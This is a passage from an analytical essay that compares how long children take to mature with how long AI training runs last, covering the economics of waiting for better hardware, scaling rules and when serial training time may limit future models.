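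A developer might instead keep an ordinary cluster running for 18 years. It would do 72 times the arithmetic of a three-month run, enough under the Chinchilla rule for a model about 8.5 times larger. But if algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, a rival who waits about three years gets the same 72-fold gain from a three-month run, for the same money, and finishes nearly 15 years earlier. With the slower algorithmic progress that Patel and Han measured, the wait would be about four and a half years.

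By the waiting formula, an 18-year run makes sense only if chips and algorithms together improve by less than 6% a year. Recent hardware has improved much faster. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do over 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The original run took about three months.

Children face no such competition. Waiting three years to have a baby does not produce one with a better brain, and what a baby can learn changes far more slowly than chips do.

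### Matching the limits in children and models

| Kind of limit | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in sequence | skills that depend on earlier skills, and one day of experience at a time | gradient steps, and attempts at long tasks |
| Scarce supply | food energy, over 40% of which goes to the brain at its childhood peak | chips and electricity |
| Cost of delay | risk of dying before reproducing | loss of ground to runs that start later |

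The limits differ most in how much a learner loses by delay. Forager adults die at about 3% a year, while progress in chips and algorithms reduces the value of an old run at a continuous rate of about 140% a year, or 47 times as fast. A human takes about 14.5 years from weaning to maturity, which is 58 times as long as a three-month run. The two ratios are close partly by luck, since developers can choose run lengths within a wide range and adult mortality isn't the only thing that sets the age of maturity. Still, the difference in losses from delay is large enough to explain most of the difference in learning time, whatever each learner has to learn.

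Carl Shulman's comparison of brains and models applies the Chinchilla rule to the total amount of learning that a human-sized brain needs. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because the rule came from language models. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a larger brain learns more in a year than a smaller one. Nobody has measured whether real brains behave that way, but the cross-species evidence does not show learning time rising in proportion to brain size.

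González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare neurons with a neural network's parameters and cite the success of larger networks as a reason to think larger human brains greatly increased ability. Their comparison is not evidence about how long a larger brain takes to train.

Gopnik compares the order of learning, in which wide exploration comes before skilled use. Gopnik also points out that a species can divide these between individuals, as when honeybee scouts search while other bees work, or when human societies have scientists. A developer can do the same with thousands of copies of a model, so the analogy gives a weaker reason for a long exploratory phase in training than in childhood. Gopnik's other example is the chicken, which matures quickly and has elaborate but narrow abilities at birth. A fresh copy of a finished model is more like a chick than a child in that it has its abilities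 from the start.

### The case that learning time will bind

Training runs are close to the maximum length that Epoch AI thinks is worthwhile, about nine months. Training compute has been growing about 5-fold a year. If that continues, the serial floor on training time will more than double every year while the time available stays the same. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, compute would reach $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP in early 2032, when the floor would be three months. The floor would reach nine months little more than a year later.

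The limit could also be closer than that calculation suggests. In Min's simulations, the fastest ordinary layout was about 150 times slower than the ideal step. Merrill and colleagues found hints that the critical batch size may level off. Developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which adds steps. Capping the length of runs encourages companies to build bigger clusters sooner, and Epoch AI names that possibility as the main reason its forecast of power demand could be too low.

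Pretraining can avoid or delay the serial time limit in several ways. Power and construction will probably slow the growth of compute before 2032. If useful batches keep growing as Zhang and colleagues found, the limit for a three-month run is about $2\times10^{33}$ FLOP, which would take nearly three more years to reach if compute grows 5-fold a year. Dividing the work more finely can close some of the gap between Min's fastest step and the ideal.

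A developer that reached the serial time limit could still lower the loss by making the model wider and the batch larger. With the number of steps fixed, the loss would fall towards a level set by Schaipp's penalty for too few steps. Each enlargement would help less than the last, so the limit on useful size would be soft rather than sharp. With Epoch AI's delay of 110 microseconds per layer, a 100-layer model could take about 700 million steps in three months, over 600 times as many as K2-Horizon's 32B run took, so the remaining penalty would probably be small.

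These replies are much weaker for reinforcement learning on tasks that take a long time to run. Larger batches and faster chips don't shorten an experiment that needs a day, and copies working in parallel can't replace a sequence of attempts in which each builds on the one before. If learning time limits models in the next few years, it will probably be here, and the limit will depend more on task length than on model size.
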